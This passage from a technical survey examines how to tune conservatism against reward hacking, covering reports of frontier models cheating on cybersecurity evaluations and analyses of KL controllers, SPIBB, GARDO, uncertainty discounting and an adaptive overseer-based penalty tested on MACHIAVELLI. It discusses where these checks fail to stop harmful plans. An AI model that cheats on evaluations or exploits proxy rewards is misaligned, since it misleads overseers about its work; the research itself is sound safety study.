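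*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend in hacking over time and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, but could not rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic relationship between success and cheating across 22 models on cybersecurity tasks.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own cybersecurity tests, attributing much of the variation in cheating to how developers trained each model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If one of these models were the reference policy and cheating scored highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cheat in at least 78%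 of runs.

AISI adds that harm could grow even if models cheat at a constant rate, because more capable models may find more damaging ways to cheat. If each incident does ten times as much damage, C rises tenfold, and q has to be ten times larger to meet the same tolerance.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the solution to a word game in progressively harder places. Models hacked less as the solution became harder to find, and two of the five always used it at the easiest level and never at any harder one. A low hacking rate may therefore reflect weak search, in which case a model that searches better could hack more without being any more inclined to.

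None of these benchmarks tests a conservatism parameter, and newer models differ in alignment training as well as capability. A direct test would hold q, β, K or λ fixed and change only the optimizer. Gao and colleagues came close, but they compared only two policy sizes, too few to establish a trend. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent that planned nine steps ahead handled the off-switch at an impact weight where a simpler learner failed, but its impact measure also looked further ahead. Carey's quantilizer experiments varied q and the task, so they do not show how a fixed q performs as the system improves.

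## Conservatism that varies with the state or with measured losses

If the proxy is more reliable in some situations than in others, a fixed conservatism parameter will be too strict where the proxy is right, too loose where it is wrong, or both.

Suppose the assistant handles equal numbers of scheduling and payment requests. For scheduling, one draft in 50 is an unusually good plan with a proxy reward of 1.5, the rest score 1, and the proxy is right about all of them. Payment requests work like the original running example, where one draft in a million is harmful and scores 2. With KL regularization, the assistant does the following:

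| β | Good plan on scheduling requests | Harmful plan on payment requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 6% | 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.015% |
| 0.07 | 96% | 62% |

If the designer tolerates harm on one payment request in 100,000, a single β for both tasks must be at least 0.43, and the assistant then finds a good scheduling plan only 6% of the time. With β = 0.07 for scheduling and 0.43 for payments, it would find a good plan 96% of the time and still meet the tolerance. To vary β this way, the system needs some evidence of where the proxy can be trusted.

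### Holding divergence at a target

The oldest adaptive design for language models adjusts β according to how far the policy has moved. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that training runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences, which made the models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and used this controller:

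e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1·e)

β rises when the policy is too far from the reference policy and falls when it is too close. Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 updates.

The controller adjusts β to the scale of the proxy reward, so if a designer multiplies the reward by ten, β eventually rises tenfold without anyone retuning it. But the designer still has to choose the target divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used 10 nats for writing cheerful text and 6 nats for vivid description, and kept β fixed at 0.1 and 0.03 on two summarization tasks. A larger divergence brought more reward but less natural text, so choosing a target involves the same tradeoff as choosing β.

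The controller also applies the same β everywhere. In the example above, with a target of 5.7 nats averaged over all requests, the controller settles at β = 0.07, so the assistant does harm on 62% of payment requests. The controller receives only the average of 3.6 nats on scheduling and 7.8 nats on payments, which contains no information about where the proxy is wrong. If the policy's divergence is below the target, the controller lowers β even when the extra divergence only helps the system exploit the proxy.

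Later users still had to tune the controller. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched over initial coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4 and discarded any run that ended with a KL divergence above 20 nats, because it associated larger divergences with repetitive reward hacking. In an experiment from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the policy moved so far that the KL term came to dominate the reward, and the proxy reward fell partway through training.

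A more selective approach measures distance for each response. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model with a compressed internal representation and penalize responses whose representations lie far from those of the reference model's responses. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that showed reward hacking appeared as outliers. Miao and colleagues suggest using the share of outliers to tune training settings or decide when to stop training. The penalty does not restrict unusual wording if the response's representation is typical. It would also miss a harmful plan that the reward model represents like an ordinary one.

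### Copying the reference policy where data are scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) varies caution with the amount of data. The method starts from a fixed dataset and the policy that collected it, and counts how often each action appears in each state. If an action appears fewer than a chosen threshold of N times in a state, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for it. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that appear at least N times.

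Suppose the old policy takes action A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only C falls below the threshold. If B looks better than A, the new policy takes B 90% of the time and C 10%, however good or bad C looks.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the old one by at most

(4·V/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ) ) − estimated improvement.

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest possible size of the total reward, and γ is the discount factor. *More for Less* (2023) rearranges this bound to give the N required for a chosen tolerance. Laroche and colleagues tested a grid with 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. For that grid, if V is 1, δ is 0.05 and the first term must be at most 0.1, the data must include about 33 million records of an action in a given state before the new policy may change that action's probability there.

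In practice, N is therefore tuned. Laroche and colleagues write that it must be large enough for safety but small enough to allow improvement. In their tests on 100,000 generated datasets per environment, SPIBB beat the earlier methods on both the average result and the average of the worst 1%.

They also tested a looser version that may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. In the three-action example, it could drop C entirely if C looked bad. This version has no safety guarantee, yet it was safer in their experiments and performed better in most of them. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) also contrasts the version that has a proof with the one that gets better results.

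Counts depend only on the dataset, so optimizing the policy can't change them. This works well in the running example if the assistant chooses from a fixed menu of plans. Suppose one good plan makes up 2% of a log of 10,000 drafts and N is 20. The good plan has about 200 records and the harmful plan almost certainly has none. The assistant then chooses the good plan almost every time, while the chance of harm stays at one in a million.

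The protection works because the log has few records of the harmful plan, so it weakens as the log grows. With 100 million drafts, the harmful plan would have about 100 records. If those records contain proxy rewards, the plan passes the threshold with a score of 2 and the assistant always carries it out.

Free text creates the opposite problem because drafts seldom repeat word for word. Nearly all of them fall below the threshold, so the assistant imitates the reference policy. Laroche and colleagues' neural-network version uses estimated *pseudo-counts* to group similar cases, but these are less certain than real counts.

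### Choosing a confidence level at run time

Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, postpone the choice of pessimism until the system is running. An ordinary lower confidence bound uses one error probability δ. Their method learns a value Q(s, a, δ) for every δ between 0 and 1, with a margin of

α · √( ln(1/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of records for that action in that state. A small δ gives a large margin and cautious behaviour. In the earlier choice between action A, with 1,000 results averaging 0.70, and action B, with ten averaging 0.85, setting α to 0.71 makes the system pick A at any δ below about 0.57 and B above it.

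As the system acts, it checks how well the values for each δ predict the rewards and states that follow, and favours the δ with the smallest errors. (The printed formula favours the largest errors, which contradicts the text and is presumably a misprint.)

In a small experiment, an agent had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. It went in an unintended direction 30% of the time in training but only 15% in testing, which made a risky shortcut worthwhile. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) with a strong penalty kept to the longer route, while the new method became less cautious over ten episodes and took the shortcut.

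Hong and colleagues then used recorded play from 17 Atari games. A score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a standard game-playing agent:

| Recorded data | CQL | New method, fixed δ | New method, adaptive δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% sample | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| 5% sample | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% of training | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

Adapting δ made a clear difference only on the third dataset, which contains weaker play. Even there, an ensemble method called REM scored 73.8, within the adaptive method's margin of error.

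Q is guaranteed to be a lower bound only in problems small enough to count every state and action. With neural networks, Hong and colleagues could not reliably distinguish recorded actions from unrecorded ones in the same state, so they estimated how familiar each state was. An ordinary plan and a harmful one for the same request get the same estimate, so only CQL's general penalty on unrecorded actions can separate them.

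Adapting δ also moves part of the tuning into deployment, as a user-set dial does, but prediction errors determine the adjustments rather than an operator. Those errors contain no information about actions the system hasn't tried, so a million accurate predictions about ordinary plans might favour a less cautious δ without providing any evidence that the harmful plan is safe.

### Penalizing only suspicious samples

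In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) train image generators with a KL penalty that applies only to images whose proxy reward looks unreliable. Starting from the exponential solution for KL regularization, they argue that when the proxy ranks two images correctly, favouring the higher-scoring one does no harm, and a penalty only slows learning.

To find these images, they compare the proxy with two other reward models. Each model gives an image a win rate, the share of other images in the batch that it beats. The uncertainty is

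win rate under the proxy − average win rate under the other two models.

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the other models has an uncertainty of 0.60 (0.95 minus the average of 0.30 and 0.40). At first, GARDO penalizes the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. It multiplies that share by 1.1 when a batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value in a recent window, and by 0.9 when the average falls below all of them.

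The printed formula limits how useful this adjustment is. If no scores tie, every model's win rates have the same average over a batch, so the average uncertainty is always zero and the share can't change. Ties can change it, such as when several images all spell their text perfectly. Otherwise, the uncertainty can help decide which images to penalize but not how many.

GARDO also resets the reference policy at least every 100 training steps and gives extra credit to good images that differ from others for the same prompt. He and colleagues trained a generator on two proxies, one for spelling text correctly and one for following instructions about objects and colours. HPSv3, a model of human preferences that GARDO did not use in training, provides a separate check on quality:

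| Method | Text proxy | HPSv3 | Instruction proxy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Same penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the credit for variety | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO achieved nearly as much proxy reward as training without a penalty and lost much less quality. But on the instruction task, its HPSv3 score fell below the original model's, while the uniform penalty raised the score. Without the reward for variety, selective penalties and resets lowered quality on both tasks, so much of the protection came from that reward. The results also don't separate the effect of penalizing only selected images from that of resetting the reference policy, which weakens the penalty over time.

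The protection also weakened with more training on the text task. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, the proxy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. If all three reward models rated the harmful plan highest, the plan's uncertainty would be zero and the penalty would probably not apply to it.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the score of each action according to two measures of disagreement:

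score = μ / (1 + λ · (0.5·σₘ + 0.5·σₕ)).

μ is the average value that five learned estimators assign to the action, σₘ is the spread of those values, and σₕ is the spread of ratings from three annotators. Singha kept λ at 2 in the main experiments.

Suppose the harmful plan has a value of 2 and both spreads are 1. Its score is 2/3 ≈ 0.67, so an ordinary plan with a value of 1 and no spread wins. If the estimators and annotators agree about the harmful plan, its score is 2 and it wins.

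The formula has two problems that subtracting a margin avoids. First, a designer who multiplies all rewards by ten must divide λ by ten to keep the same choices. Second, uncertainty raises the scores of actions with negative values. An action worth −2 with both spreads at 1 scores −0.67, which is higher than the score of an action worth −1 with no uncertainty. The paper's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes positive values.

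Singha tested the method on a six-by-six grid with a goal worth 10 and a trap that appeared to be worth 4 but was harmful. An ordinary learner visited the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting for disagreement among the estimators reduced this to four visits, and discounting for disagreement among the annotators reduced it to nine. Discounting for both reduced it to almost zero, while measuring both without discounting left it at 13.5.

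The test made the traps easy to recognize. One simulated annotator's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere, so disagreement was high exactly where the reward was wrong. The data therefore had the method's assumption built in, that larger reward errors come with more disagreement. Real annotators could agree on a wrong answer, and Singha notes that the estimators can too.

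It is also unclear how useful the resulting agent was. Its average true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by incurring the 0.1 step penalty for all 40 steps without reaching the goal. However, its observed return of 9.1 suggests it did reach the goal.

### Adjusting λ from observed losses

All these designs are attempts to infer where the proxy might be wrong. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, instead adjust the impact weight λ after observing whether each action caused harm. Their method keeps updating λ as the system runs, whereas Prinster and colleagues' conformal method, described earlier, chooses a cap from recorded losses.

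Their penalty has the form of AUP's, but scores from a group of overseers replace the auxiliary values. An overseer can be a smaller language model or any other rule that gives an action a number. The penalty Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a default action, such as doing nothing. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own score for the action, and then updates

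λ ← λ + η · (loss − target).

The loss is between 0 and 1, the target is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and a target of 0.05, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to undo the increase from one such loss. Because this rule sets λ, Overman and Bayati leave out AUP's scaling term.

The guarantee has three main conditions:

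- There are finitely many states and actions.
- The default action never causes a loss.
- Every other action has a penalty above zero.

Under these conditions there is a weight λ̄ at which the system always takes the default action. It is the largest value of (U − U of the default)/Δ over all states and actions, or zero if no action beats the default. If λ starts at λ₀, no higher than λ̄ + η, the average loss over the first T actions is at most

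target + ( (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ) / T.

λ can never rise above λ̄ + η, because losses stop once it reaches λ̄. Each loss raises λ by a known amount, so a limit on λ also limits the total loss. The argument makes no assumption about which situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

The bound can be loose at first. If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0, η is 0.1 and the target is 5%, the bound on the average loss is 16% after 100 actions and 5.1% after 10,000. A delay of up to D actions in observing losses adds at most D/T. Random errors in the observed losses average out over time, but a judge that is consistently wrong by 0.05 can add 0.05 to the average loss.

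The long-run guarantee doesn't require good overseers. But if they barely distinguish a harmful action from the default, λ̄ is very large, and λ may have to rise so far that the system also stops taking most useful actions.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, which tracks violations such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 served as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game:

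| Setting | Violations | Highest λ | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0.0% | – | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to the targets. Overman and Bayati think 100 steps were too few for the rate to stabilize when the target was 5%. At a target of 15%, violations fell by about two fifths with no loss of reward, while at 5% the agent earned only slightly more than one that always took the default. Rewards varied by roughly 7 to 13 points between runs, so small differences in reward are weak evidence.

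The test gave the controller better information than many deployments would. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 checked every available action for violations, which supplied both the loss and a safe default. The guarantee covers only violations that this detector recognizes. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that real losses may be visible only occasionally or through an unreliable judge, and that some tasks have no obvious safe default.

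### Why learning from losses suits rare catastrophes poorly

Overman and Bayati also say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. They recommend combining it with monitoring individual actions.

The earlier impact example, where any λ between 1.67 and 2.5 is both useful and safe, shows the problem. Suppose the controller starts at λ = 0 with η = 0.1 and a target of 5%. The assistant carries out the harmful plan 18 times before λ passes 1.67. It then chooses ordinary plans, but each harmless action lowers λ slightly. Eventually λ falls below 1.67 and the assistant carries out the harmful plan again. From then on it does so once every 20 actions.

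The controller reached a safe weight and then moved away from it, because it lowers λ after harmless actions. If the harmful plan's measured impact is only 0.7, the result is worse, because no weight makes the assistant choose an ordinary plan. The assistant instead alternates between causing harm, on 5% of actions, and doing nothing on the rest.

Setting a very low target doesn't solve this, because the bound allows extra losses beyond those the target rate permits, however small the target is. With λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, it allows 11. A designer who knows λ̄ can remove these extra losses by starting at λ̄ + η, but with a target of one in a million, the system then takes the default action a million times before it tries anything else.
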